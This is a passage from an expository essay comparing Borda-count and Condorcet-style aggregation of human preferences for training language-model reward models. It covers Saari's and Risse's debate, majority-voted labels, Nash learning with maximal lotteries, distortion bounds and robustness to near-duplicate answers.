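Zwicker's analysis also casts doubt on the idea that a cyclic part represents irrational voters. One person who ranks the answers in the order *x*, *y*, *z* contributes a margin of 1 to each comparison. The margins for *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* add up to 2, but the margin for *x* over *z* is only 1. The three margins therefore split into a transitive part of 2/3 for *x* over *y*, 2/3 for *y* over *z* and 4/3 for *x* over *z*, plus a cycle of 1/3. So even a perfectly consistent person has a cyclic part, and removing it makes their preference for *x* over *z* count twice as much as their preference for *x* over *y*.

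Saari notices the same thing and counts it in Borda's favour, because he thinks the top option should lead the bottom one by more than it leads the middle one. That is a reasonable view about how to weight preferences, but someone can count each pairwise preference once without assuming that anyone is irrational.

### Risse's reply

The philosopher Mathias Risse (2005) gives the most detailed answer to Saari in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*. The paper continued a dispute of several years. Saari had criticised an earlier article by Risse, and Risse (2003) had replied in *Democracy and Social Choice* that Saari's mathematics was sound but his reasoning from it contained fallacies.

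Risse defends a rule, usually called Kemeny's rule, that chooses the ranking with the most support across all pairwise votes. He doesn't defend the form of pairwise voting that produces cycles. In the running example, the ranking *y*, *x*, *z* agrees with 55 people on *y* over *x*, 55 on *y* over *z* and 100 on *x* over *z*. Its total of 210 is the highest of any ranking, so the rule chooses it. The Borda ranking *x*, *y*, *z* gets 200.

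He accepts that opposite rankings cancel, since his rule also satisfies this condition, but he mentions a possible doubt. If one person ranks the options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, cancelling the two rankings discards the evidence that someone finds A bad and someone finds C bad, which might count in favour of B.

Risse rejects the claim that full cycles cancel. Saari's reason is that each option occupies every position once, so none has an advantage. Risse objects that this reason concerns fairness to the options, whereas Saari wants to know which voters can leave without changing the will of the people. If the people who rank the answers *x*, *y*, *z*, then *y*, *z*, *x*, and then *z*, *x*, *y* all leave, *x* loses two supporters against *y* while *y* loses only one against *x*. The losses are also two to one in the other two comparisons. If the will of the people consists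 of their views on pairs, removing the cycle changes it.

Risse proposes another condition, under which a group cancels only if each pairwise preference in it is matched by an opposite one. Both Borda and Risse's own rule satisfy this condition. To single out Borda, Saari must also give a reason for cancelling cycles. Risse thinks the only available reason is that voting should measure each option's overall standing in people's rankings, which is already the view of voting behind Borda. Someone who thinks voting should find the best-supported ranking has no reason to agree.

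He answers that the charge about irrational voters applies only to the simple form of pairwise voting. His own rule always chooses at least one ranking, so it never returns a cycle. There are cyclic voters only if some people lack a consistent ranking, and in that case the usual Borda count can't be used either, because those people have no ranking to submit.

Saari also complained that Kemeny's rule can be unstable. With 17,000 voters and two rankings tied for the most support, one more voter could decide whether an option comes first or last. Risse replies that small changes can always be decisive under majority rule, and that a rule for choosing between whole rankings will sometimes jump from one to another. He thinks it is a mistake to reject a rule for a surprising consequence, or for violating a plausible-looking condition, without asking whether the reasons for the rule also justify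 that feature. By this standard, he finds that Saari can't refute Condorcet's supporters. He believes they can't refute Borda's supporters either, and that both methods are reasonable.

### Saari's rejoinder

In *Which is better*, Saari (2006) questions how much Risse means by "reasonable". Brams and Sanver had found that approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they approve of, could reproduce the outcomes of nearly all proposed voting methods while everyone voted sincerely. Risse welcomed this finding as support for his view that several methods are reasonable. Saari answers that these outcomes may include the election of a candidate whom the voters don't want, perhaps even the Condorcet loser.

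This complaint is fair. If a method counts as reasonable whenever it has an intelligible purpose and some arguments in its favour, very few methods will be unreasonable. But a reason for cancelling cycles is still missing.

Saari also argues that Borda can be used when preferences are cyclic. Pairwise choices are enough to compute Borda totals, and cyclic preferences then cancel, leaving a tie. He and a colleague had used this in engineering decisions, where cyclic data occur. He is right, and this matters for reward models because annotators usually compare pairs and may well contradict themselves.

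However, the reply weakens his charge about lost information. If Borda scores depend only on the pairwise totals, they can't distinguish consistent voters from cyclic ones any better than Kemeny's rule can. The two groups of 100 people described earlier have the same Borda scores and the same majority margins. Borda and Kemeny's rule start from the same numbers and combine them differently. A reward model trained on anonymous comparisons can't distinguish the two kinds of voters either, because the data doesn't record which choices came from the same person.

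### Whether cancelling cycles assumes the conclusion

Almost anyone can accept a modest version of the claim about cycles. If the rankings consist only of a full cycle, the result should be a tie, as in Maskin's proof. Kemeny's rule produces a three-way tie between rankings in this case, and the Copeland rule, which counts majority victories, produces a three-way tie between the options themselves.

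Saari also needs a full cycle to make no difference when it is part of a larger group, and an advocate of majorities can explain why it should make one. The 33 people who joined the running example were tied among themselves, but 22 of them preferred *x* to *y* and only 11 preferred *y* to *x*. In the combined group, *z* loses heavily to *x* and clearly to *y*, so the serious choice is between *x* and *y*, and the views of the 33 on that choice are relevant. Calling the cycle's effect a distortion presupposes that majorities on pairs don't matter in themselves, so the argument is circular when used against someone who thinks they do.

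Saari's argument is more persuasive to someone who wants a measure of welfare. Suppose a developer knows only people's rankings and expects a first choice to be worth 1, a second choice *u* and a last choice 0, whoever the person is and whatever the answer. A full cycle then adds 1 + *u* to every answer's expected total, so it doesn't affect which answer is best, whatever the value of *u*. A utilitarian with so little information should therefore agree with Saari that cycles cancel. This conclusion comes from adding up people's expected utilities, and it is equally compatible with every rule that awards points by rank.

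To single out Borda, Saari must also assume that opposite rankings cancel, which is harder to justify as a claim about welfare. Suppose one user likes long technical explanations and another likes one-line answers, but both would be almost as happy with a clear paragraph. Their rankings of the three answers are opposites. If each user's favorite is worth 1 to them, the paragraph 0.9, and their least favorite 0, the paragraph totals 1.8 and each of the other answers totals 1. Cancelling the two rankings would treat all three answers as equally good for this pair. That would be correct only if the paragraph were worth 0.5 to them on average.

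Risse rejected the condition about cycles and accepted this one, but a utilitarian has more reason to doubt it. It brings back an assumption that the argument from symmetry had seemed to avoid, that a middle answer is worth halfway between the best and the worst. Whether that is true depends on how much people gain from each answer, which the symmetry of their rankings doesn't show.

Even the cancelling of cycles depends on knowing nothing beyond the rankings. Suppose the person who ranks the answers *x*, *y*, *z* is choosing how to pay for college and has ten times as much at stake as each of the other two people, who rank them *y*, *z*, *x* and *z*, *x*, *y*. If a middle answer is worth half as much as a favourite and a last answer is worth nothing, the totals are 10.5 for *x*, 6 for *y* and 1.5 for *z*. So *x* is by far the best answer for the group, even though the three rankings are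 still symmetrical.

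## The case for majority comparisons

In the running example, the Borda count picks *x*, although 55 of the 100 people would vote to replace it with *y*. *y* would then survive any further vote, because it also beats *z* by 55 to 45. Advocates of Condorcet's criterion think this is enough to show that *x* is the wrong choice. Some appeal to equality and hold that everyone should have the same say in the choice between *x* and *y*. Others think that a majority is more likely than a minority to be right about which answer is better. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other.

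### An equal say in each comparison

In a straight vote between *x* and *y*, everyone counts once. Under the Borda count, each of the 55 gives *y* a one-point lead over *x*, while each of the 45 gives *x* a two-point lead over *y* by ranking *z* between them. The minority therefore outweighs the majority by 90 points to 55.

A defender of Borda can reply that everyone's comparison between their favourite and least favourite options counts double. For the 45 it is *x* against *y*, and for the 55 it is *y* against *z*. Everyone hands out the same points, so nobody has more influence over the ranking as a whole. Both sides want people to have equal influence, but defenders of majority comparisons want it over each comparison, while defenders of Borda want it over the whole ranking.

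A legislature that decides one motion at a time has good reason to care about each comparison. Developers do something similar when they show users two versions of a model and count how many prefer each. A version that answered *x* would lose such a test to one that answered *y*. A developer who trained on Borda scores and then tested by majority would be using two criteria that can conflict.

The argument from equality doesn't show that *y* is better for people. To show that, an advocate would also have to claim that the people on each side of a comparison have about the same amount at stake. In the running example, the 45 fall from their best answer to their worst if *y* replaces *x*. On a common scale, the 55 would have as much at stake only if *x* were about as bad for them as *z*.

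### Majorities as evidence

Condorcet trusted majorities because he saw votes as evidence of which answer is better. Suppose one of two answers is better, and each person independently has a 55% chance of picking it. A majority of 101 people will then be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 people more than 99.9% of the time.

For three or more answers, Condorcet assumed that each person judges every pair independently, with the same probability, above one half, of being right. In *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988), Peyton Young found that under this model, Kemeny's rule, which Risse defends, chooses the ranking most likely to be correct. But if people are barely better than chance, the single answer most likely to be best is the Borda winner, which may not be the Condorcet winner.

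The running example shows why. Three answers have six possible orders, and each answer comes first in two of them. To find how likely *x* is to be best, we add the likelihoods of the two orders that put it first. If people are barely better than chance, all six orders are almost equally likely, and each pairwise vote for *x* adds the same small amount of evidence. The answer with the most pairwise votes, and so the highest Borda count, is then the most likely to be best. If people are more reliable, one order is much more likely than the others, and the answer it puts first is the most likely to be best. Here that order is *y*, *x*, *z*, which agrees with 210 of the 300 pairwise votes.

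With 100 people, *x* is more likely than *y* to be the best answer if each person's chance of judging a pair correctly is below about 51.2%, and *y* is more likely above that. With 1,000 people and the same shares, the threshold is about 50.1%. The agreement of 210 votes out of 300 suggests a chance of about 70%, at which *y* is nearly 4,800 times as likely as *x* to be the best answer. Young's result therefore refutes the claim that Condorcet's model always favours the Condorcet winner, but it does little to support using Borda in practice when there are many annotators.

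A more serious weakness of Condorcet's model here is that it treats every pair as equally hard to judge, so each vote in the running example should split about 70 to 30. In fact, everyone prefers *x* to *z*, while the other two votes split 55 to 45. If people notice large differences in quality more easily than small ones, the Bradley–Terry model is more natural. It makes the 300 choices more probable than Condorcet's model does, and its most likely scores put *x* first. Treating votes as evidence can therefore support either answer, depending on how people make mistakes. If the two groups simply want different things, there is no correct answer for either model to estimate.

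### Cycles and consistency

Borda's defenders also object that majority comparisons don't always produce a winner. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) points out that a Borda winner always exists, whereas the public web-search dataset MSLR-WEB10k has no Condorcet winner. The paper adds that the Borda winner can be more robust to estimation errors. In the running example, *y* would have about an 18% chance of failing to win a majority of 100 independent comparisons with *x*.

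Majority cycles are likely to be common when there are many answers. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, cite a result by Liu and colleagues that with only three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. A cycle among mediocre answers is harmless if some other answer beats them all. When no answer beats all the others, a Condorcet advocate needs a second rule. The simplest is Black's rule, which chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.

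Young's consistency axiom raises a harder problem. If two separate groups each choose a set of winning answers and the sets overlap, the axiom requires the combined group to choose exactly the answers in both sets. Young characterized the Borda count in 1974 with this axiom and three others (Goto and Nakada, 2026, *Recursive Borda Aggregation*). The others require a rule to treat all options alike, to follow a lone voter's ranking, and to declare a tie when every pairwise vote is evenly split.

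No rule that always picks the Condorcet winner, and treats all people equally and all answers equally, can satisfy consistency. The full cycle of 33 people from Saari's argument proves this. Such a rule must choose *y* for the original 100 people and declare a three-way tie for the 33, so consistency requires it to choose *y* for the combined group. But *x* is the Condorcet winner among all 133.

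A developer could encounter this failure when pooling data from two countries, if the answer that won in both no longer won overall. It can't happen when the same answer is the Condorcet winner in both countries, because its majorities in each country add up to majorities in the pooled data. The proof also applies only to rules that pick winning answers. Kemeny's rule, which picks whole rankings, is consistent in that if two groups choose the same ranking, so does the combined group. A utilitarian should still count the failure against Condorcet rules, for the same reason as with Maskin's ranking consistency.

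### Elimination by Borda score

Some voting rules use Borda scores and still always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. Baldwin's rule removes the answer with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores among the remaining answers, and repeats. In each round, Nanson's rule removes every answer whose score is average or lower. In the running example, *z* has 45 points, which is the lowest score and the only one not above the average of 100, so both rules remove it. *y* then beats *x* by 55 to 45.

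A Condorcet winner always survives because its Borda score is above average in every round. According to Goto and Nakada, Smith showed in 1973 that among elimination rules that award points by rank, only those that use Borda scores guarantee this. The University of Melbourne has used such rules. Marquette, Michigan, also used them but gave them up in 1933 because the counting was too complicated.

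Goto and Nakada prove that none of these rules satisfies full consistency. The rules also discard evidence that defenders of the Borda count value. In the first round, the position of *z* counts as evidence that the minority strongly prefers *x* to *y*, but in the second round the rule ignores it. Someone who believes that ranks show strength of preference has no reason to discard that evidence just because *z* can no longer win.

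### Majority-voted labels

Developers can apply majority rule in training without changing the reward model. They ask several annotators about each pair and train on only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects do this deliberately, because they regard the minority's choices as noise.

Xiao and colleagues show that the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, as the theorem about Borda scores implies. Once majority voting has turned every share into 0% or 100%, an answer's average share is the fraction of contests it wins. In the running example, *y* wins two contests, *x* wins one and *z* wins none, so the reward model ranks them *y*, *x*, *z*. A Condorcet winner always comes first because it wins every contest.

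The labels no longer record the size of each majority, so a vote of 51 to 49 gets the same label as a unanimous one. In the running example, training could always reduce the loss by moving the scores further apart. The gap between *y* and *x* would then depend on when training stopped, or on a penalty for large scores. Since that gap affects how often the language model gives *y*, a narrow majority can have as much effect as an overwhelming one.

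The method also needs many annotators per pair. If three randomly chosen people compared *x* with *y*, a majority would prefer *y* only 57% of the time. With 101 people, the figure would be 84%, but few developers would pay for that many judgements of the same pair.

Usually only one person labels each pair of responses. Xiao and colleagues argue that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice. With a single label per pair, the share of labelers who prefer a given response is always 0% or 100%, so the reward model gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner in the data, if there is one. That response may not be the Condorcet winner in the population.

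Suppose a different random person labels each of the three pairs in the running example. Then *y* wins both of its comparisons only 30% of the time, *x* wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 25% of the time. On average, *x* wins 1.45 comparisons, *y* wins 1.10 and *z* wins 0.45, which are the Borda points divided by 100. A reward model trained on many similar prompts in effect averages over such draws, so collecting only one label per pair is likely to restore the Borda ranking.

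### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, compares answers in pairs instead of giving each one a single score. Developers train a preference model to predict how often people will prefer one answer to another. The language model then learns by playing a game, usually against earlier versions of itself, in which each player produces an answer and the one people prefer wins. The goal is an equilibrium, a way of answering that no opponent can beat more than half of the time.

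For a single prompt with no drift penalty, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it, which is *y* in the running example.

The lottery becomes random when majorities form a cycle. Suppose *x* beats *y* by a margin of 10 percentage points, *y* beats *z* by 20 and *z* beats *x* by 30. The maximal lottery gives *x* a third of the time, *y* half of the time and *z* a sixth of the time. Against an opponent who always answers *x*, it loses 10 points half of the time and gains 30 points a sixth of the time, so it breaks even on average. The same is true against *y* and *z*.

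Maximal lotteries also meet a version of the consistency requirement. If the same lottery is maximal in two groups, no other lottery beats it in either one. The margins in the combined group are weighted averages of the margins in the two groups, so it is maximal there too. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because the 100 people and the 33 have different maximal lotteries.

The lottery's randomness would be awkward in an election, but it matters less for language models, which already choose their words partly at random. A more serious objection is that the lottery offers no compromise when there is no cycle. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every other, the lottery gives that answer every time, however much the other 49% dislike it.

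### How much welfare each rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare these methods by the average utility they produce. A method's distortion is the highest average utility achievable with full knowledge of people's utilities, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half the best possible average.

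They assume that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in scores replaced by η times the difference in that person's utilities. The number η is the same for everyone and sets how reliably choices follow utilities. The people in the data are drawn at random from the population. For the Borda results, the two answers in each comparison are also drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The bounds below assume unlimited data.

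If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

when there are many possible answers. For large η, this is about η/2. Maximal lotteries achieve it exactly. The distortion of the Borda count is at least about η for large η, and at most the square of the expression above. For three values of η, the formulas give:

| η | Chance of choosing the best possible answer over the worst | Maximal lottery | Borda, at least | Borda, at most |
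|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues use the middle value as an illustration and call 2.34 a reasonable guarantee. This guarantee means a maximal lottery achieves at least about 43% of the best possible average utility.

Some loss is unavoidable because people's choices barely change when a strong preference becomes even stronger. Suppose η = 4.6 and 10.5% of people have utility 1 for answer *a* and 0 for every other answer. The remaining people have utility 0 for *a* and 0.05 for every other answer. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one balance, and every pair of answers splits 50 to 50. The average utility of *a* is about 0.105 and that of every other answer is about 0.045, but nothing in the data distinguishes *a* from the rest, so a method can only guess,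 and with many answers it will almost always guess wrong.

If each person makes several comparisons, a method that tracks who made which choice might find *a*, but Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still holds for any method that gives a Condorcet loser no more than an equal share of the probability. Borda and maximal lotteries are both such methods. Their proof changes the example slightly so that *a* loses every majority vote but still has by far the highest average utility, which counts against treating majority comparisons as a measure of welfare.

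The proof for maximal lotteries is short. Let *s* be the average slope of the logistic curve between 0 and η, and note that its slope at 0 is 1/4. For any two answers,

(share of *a* over *b*) − 1/2 ≤ η × (average utility of *a* / 4 − *s* × average utility of *b*)

The same inequality holds when *a* is a lottery. A maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with the best answer, so the left side is at least zero. The best average utility is therefore at most 1/(4*s*) times the lottery's, which equals the lower limit above. The Borda winner, however, might lose to the best answer. Only its average win rate against rivals is certain to be at least as high as the best answer's, so the proof has to use the inequality twice, which squares the factor.

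An example from the same paper shows how Borda can do worse. With η = 4.6, suppose about 10% of people have utility 1 for *b*, 0.57 for *a* and 0 for *c*. Another 8% have 1 for *a*, 0 for *b* and 0.05 for *c*. The rest have 0 for *a* and *b* and slightly more than 0.05 for *c*. Then *a* ties with *b*, and *c* narrowly beats *b*. If annotators nearly always see *b* as the rival, *c* gets the highest Borda score, although its average utility is only about 0.045, compared with about 0.14 for *a*. A direct comparison would favour *a* over *c* by about 54 to 46. The example depends on a very uneven mix of rivals, which affects Borda scores but not majority margins.

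### With a limit on drift

In practice, training also keeps the language model close to the original one. Gölz and colleagues therefore compare each method with the best that any model could achieve while staying at least as close to the original. Nash learning has the same guarantee regardless of what the original model is, how close to it the trained model must stay, and whether developers enforce this with a fixed limit or a penalty.

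RLHF does much worse. Its distortion can grow exponentially with η and has no upper bound if the two answers in a comparison aren't drawn independently. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting.

The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the model can give. Suppose again that η = 4.6, and that 96% of people have utility 1 for *c*, 0.22 for *a* and 0 for *b*. The other 4% have utility 1 for *b* and 0 for *a* and *c*. If 99% of the answers in the comparisons are *c*, the scores of *a* and *b* depend almost entirely on how often each beats *c*. Because the 4% strongly prefer *b* to *c* but are indifferent between *a* and *c*, *b* beats *c* about 4.9% of the time and *a* beats *c* about 4.6% of the time, so *b* gets the higher score.

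This would be harmless if the model could give *c*, which has the highest score. But if the original model almost never gives *c*, the limit on drift forces a choice between *a* and *b*. RLHF selects *b*, which has an average utility of 0.04, over *a*, which has about 0.21. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares *a* with *b* directly, and most people prefer *a*.

Developers may rarely face such an extreme mismatch. In the standard procedure that Xiao and colleagues describe, the answers in each comparison come from the same model that developers then train. Gölz and colleagues don't know how large RLHF's distortion is in that case, only that it can be at least as large as the lower bound for Borda. Their verdict on RLHF is also disputed. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 paper that revisits the question, subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

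The results also apply to public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, users judge which of two anonymous language models gave the better answer, and the site ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than another on the list. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the pairs aren't independent draws and the bound for Borda doesn't apply.

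### What a worst-case ratio leaves open

A method with lower distortion doesn't necessarily do better in every case, or even in most. In the running example, if the rankings contain no mistakes and everyone's best answer is worth 1 and their worst 0, *y* averages 0.55 and *x* averages between 0.45 and 1. The average for *x* can therefore be up to 1.82 times that for *y*, while the average for *y* can be at most 1.22 times that for *x*. On these assumptions, the worst-case test favours *x*, Borda's choice, even though Condorcet's advocates use this example against Borda.

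The verdict also depends heavily on how people choose. The older literature on distortion assumes that voters always choose the option they prefer. Under that assumption, Borda and every rule that elects Condorcet winners have infinite distortion. The best rule that doesn't use chance is plurality voting, which Gölz and colleagues say most voting theorists disregard. They see this result as a defect of the older approach and a reason to assume noisy choices. But nobody knows which model of choice is right, and a ranking of methods that changes so much between models is a weak basis for preferring one method.

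A ratio also depends on where zero utility is set. In the example where every pair splits evenly, *a* has about 2.3 times the average utility of its rivals. If every answer gave everyone 0.5 more utility, nobody's choices would change, but the ratio would fall to about 1.1. The loss from choosing a rival over *a* would still be 0.06 per person. Whether that loss is serious depends on what a unit of utility represents, which can't be determined from the bounds.

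Measured losses can be much smaller than the bounds allow. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees as their utilities and simulated one comparison per person for training. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in whichever group of people did worst. A new method that could give different groups different coffees reduced this to 1.08. Choosing among four coffees is very different from choosing among a language model's answers, but the experiment suggests that the worst cases may be unusual.

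Brodkey and colleagues also show how much average utility can be lost by giving everyone the same answer. If half of the users have utility 1 for one answer and 0 for another, and the other half have the reverse, every lottery over the two answers gives an average of 0.5. A system that could identify each user's group could give everyone their favourite and achieve an average of 1. In the running example, it would give *y* to the 55 and *x* to the 45, without having to choose between Borda and Condorcet. This isn't possible when users give no sign of their group, or when everyone has to live with the same answer.

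### When the two criteria agree

Borda and majority comparisons give the same ranking under a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If *a* wins at least half of its comparisons with *b*, and *b* wins at least half of its comparisons with *c*, the condition requires *a*'s share of wins against *c* to be at least the larger of those two shares. If *a* beats *b* 60% of the time and *b* beats *c* 70% of the time, *a* must beat *c* at least 70% of the time.

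It follows that if a majority prefers *a* to *b*, then *a* does at least as well as *b* against every third answer *c*. If *b* beats *c*, this follows from the definition. If *c* beats *b* but loses to *a*, then *a* does better than *b* against *c*. If *c* beats both, then by the condition applied to *c*, *a* and *b* in that order, *c* beats *b* by at least as much as it beats *a*. Since *a* also beats *b*, it has the higher average share. Borda therefore ranks every pair of answers as the majority does, provided both answers face the same mix of rivals.

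The running example fails the condition. Since 55% prefer *y* to *x* and everyone prefers *x* to *z*, the condition requires everyone to prefer *y* to *z*, but only 55% do. The majorities don't form a cycle, so the absence of cycles isn't enough for agreement.

If the pooled comparisons follow a Bradley–Terry model, the condition holds, because a larger gap in scores always means a larger share. The condition is most plausible when annotators share a standard and differ mainly through error. It can easily fail when groups want different things, even if every person in them chooses with Bradley–Terry noise. A developer with enough comparisons of the same answers can check the shares. If the condition holds for a prompt, the choice between Borda and Condorcet does not change the ranking.

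## How the verdict depends on which answers are compared

An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers annotators compare it with, and how often. In the running example, *x*, *y* and *z* have so far appeared equally often. If *z* appeared rarely enough, *y* would outrank *x*, even though nobody's preferences had changed. This is hard to accept in a measure of welfare, because whether *x* is better than *y* for 100 people should depend on what those two answers would do for them, not on how often a language model produced a third.

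### The running example with uneven sampling

Suppose a developer draws both answers in each comparison from the same pool, and *z* makes up a share *w* of that pool. If an answer meets a copy of itself, the comparison counts as a tie. Against *z*, *x* wins 100% of choices and *y* wins 55%, so *x* does better by 45 percentage points. Against *x*, *y* wins 55% and *x* ties at 50%. Against *y*, *y* ties at 50% and *x* wins 45%. In both of these cases *y* does better by 5 points. Therefore

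Borda score of *x* − Borda score of *y* = 0.45*w* − 0.05(1 − *w*) = 0.5*w* − 0.05

So *x* outranks *y* exactly when *w* is more than 10%. How *x* and *y* divide the rest of the pool doesn't matter, because *y* scores 5 points higher than *x* against either one.

The same result follows from the weight each person's preference gets. The Borda count measures the gap between *x* and *y* in a person's ranking as the share of the pool ranked between them plus half the combined share of *x* and *y*. The gap is (1 + *w*)/2 for the 45 people who put *z* in between and (1 − *w*)/2 for the other 55. The table assumes that *x* and *y* divide the rest of the pool equally.

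| Share of *z* | Score of *x* | Score of *y* | Weight of a minority member's preference, relative to a majority member's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.501 | 0.526 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.528 | 0.528 | 1.2 |
| 33% | 0.650 | 0.533 | 2 |
| 60% | 0.790 | 0.540 | 4 |

The scores in the third row are lower than the earlier 0.725 and 0.55 only because they include ties between copies. The people and their feelings are the same in every row, but the Borda count treats the minority's preference as four times as strong as the majority's at a share of 60% and as barely stronger at a share of 5%.

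### Arrow's condition as an objection

Under Arrow's IIA, the order of *x* and *y* must depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count violated this condition when the minority moved *z* to last place and *y* overtook *x*. Removing *z* altogether also puts *y* ahead, by 55 to 45. Maskin treats the two cases as equivalent. Arrow's framework has a fixed list of candidates, so Maskin represents a candidate who doesn't run as one whom everybody ranks last.

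Uneven sampling is a harder case for Borda's defenders because nobody's preferences change when a developer samples *z* more often. When the minority moved *z*, Maskin could argue that the change in their ranking was evidence of how strongly they preferred *x* to *y*.

Maskin's theorem doesn't cover this case either. It requires a rule to treat all options alike, and his modified version of IIA lets the number of options between *x* and *y* matter, but not which options they are. A Borda score with unequal weights violates both conditions because common answers count for more than rare ones. The theorem therefore singles out the Borda count with equal weights, not the rule a reward model follows when some answers are more common than others.

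Nehring (2018) raises a similar objection in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, which explicitly seeks a welfare criterion based on rankings. He accepts that a third option can affect the choice between two others, because it may provide relevant information. But he points out that it may not, and that the Borda count is very sensitive to options that everyone considers worse than one already available. Adding enough of them can make almost any option win, provided no other option is better for everybody.

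For example, suppose 10 of 100 people prefer *x* to *y* and the other 90 prefer *y* to *x*. We then add nine slightly worse versions of *x*, which everyone ranks directly below it. Each of the 90 still gives *y* a one-point lead over *x*, but each of the other 10 now gives *x* a ten-point lead over *y*. These leads total 100 points for *x* and 90 for *y*, so *x* now wins, even though everyone has ranked the answers honestly and nobody has changed their mind about *x* and *y*.

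### Near-copies in language-model data

The answers in a preference dataset mostly come from a language model, which can easily produce more, whereas an election usually has a short list of candidates who each decided to stand. Halpern and colleagues explain that these models tend to give only a few kinds of answer to a prompt, so the same content appears many times with different wording, order or length. The number of versions of each answer depends as much on how the developer sampled and filtered the text as on what people want.

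The ranking can change during training. Suppose annotators compare answers from the original model in the earlier illustration, which gives *z* 30% of the time. This is above the 10% threshold, so *x* outranks *y*. Training on these comparisons with β = 5 would reduce the share of *z* to about 3%. If the developer then collected new comparisons from the trained model, *y* would outrank *x*. Further rounds would not reverse this, because *z* ranks last whatever the weights are and so becomes rarer each time.

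Voting theorists study this kind of problem as a failure of independence of clones, a condition that Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987. Two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. The condition requires that removing one of them not affect whether the winner comes from the pair. In the running example, *x* and *z* are clones, since nobody ranks *y* between them. Removing *z* changes the winner from *x* to *y*, so the example that Maskin uses to defend the Borda count also shows that the Borda count violates independence of clones.

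The position of *z* is evidence of a strong preference only if *z* is a distinct answer and not a clumsier edit of *x*. The rankings are identical in both cases, so a developer can tell them apart only by reading the answers.

### Robustness to approximate clones

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define clones by the content of answers instead of by rankings. They represent each answer as a point in a space, so that similar answers are close together, and assume that nobody's reward for an answer changes abruptly over a short distance. A training method is robust to approximate clones if adding an answer close enough to an existing one has only a small effect. More exactly, for any tolerance, however small, there must be a distance within which

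- the new answer and the one it resembles get scores that differ by no more than the tolerance, and
- no existing answer's score changes by more than the tolerance.

The definition applies when there are enough comparisons for the observed shares to match the population's. With less data, a near-copy can provide new evidence about an answer, so the answer's scores should be allowed to change.

Procaccia and colleagues use a population of three groups to prove that standard reward learning lacks this property. In it, 40% of people tend to prefer *a* to *b* to *c*, 30% tend to prefer *c* to *a* to *b*, and 30% tend to prefer *b* to *c* to *a*. Everyone chooses with Bradley–Terry noise. Overall, *a* beats *b* 64% of the time and *b* beats *c* 64% of the time, but *c* beats *a* 55% of the time. The table gives the Borda scores before and after adding an exact copy of *c*.

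| Answer | Without the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| *b* | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| *c* | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Adding the copy raises *c*'s share of the comparisons from a third to a half. Since *b* does well against *c* and *a* does badly, *b* overtakes *a*. The copy therefore changes whether *a* or *b* wins, even though it gives the developer no new information.

Developers could merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to handle. If developers merged answers whose similarity exceeded a fixed cut-off, a trivial edit could still change the ranking by moving two answers below the cut-off, so that they counted twice instead of once.

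### How the weighted loss works

Procaccia and colleagues instead give each answer a weight that falls as similar answers accumulate around it. Their method has four steps:

1. Represent every answer as a point, for instance by using an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text.
2. Choose a region that stands for all possible answers.
3. Give each sampled answer a weight equal to the share of the region that is closer to it than to any other sampled answer.
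4. Train the reward model as usual, but multiply the loss on each comparison by the weights of the two answers. The penalty on large scores uses the weights too.

In their illustration, the region is a square with sides of length 1 and sampled answers at three of its corners. The answers at (0, 0) and (1, 1) each get a weight of 37.5%, and the one at (1, 0) between them gets 25%. Adding a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) leaves (0, 0) with 34% and (1, 0) with 24%. The two similar answers share the remaining 42%, only slightly more than the single answer had before. With equal weights, their combined share would have risen from a third to a half.

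The trained model then ranks answers by a weighted Borda score, in which each rival counts in proportion to its weight. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones. They also show that the weighted loss approximates the ordinary loss that would result if annotators had compared answers from the whole region, with each missing answer replaced by the nearest sampled one.

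Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward, but adding near-copies to the data put art first. With the weighted loss, adding them hardly changed the averages. The theoretical problem can therefore appear in neural reward models trained on text. The experiment doesn't show how common the problem is, because the annotators were simulated and, as the researchers acknowledge, real answers to such a prompt might not fall into such distinct categories.

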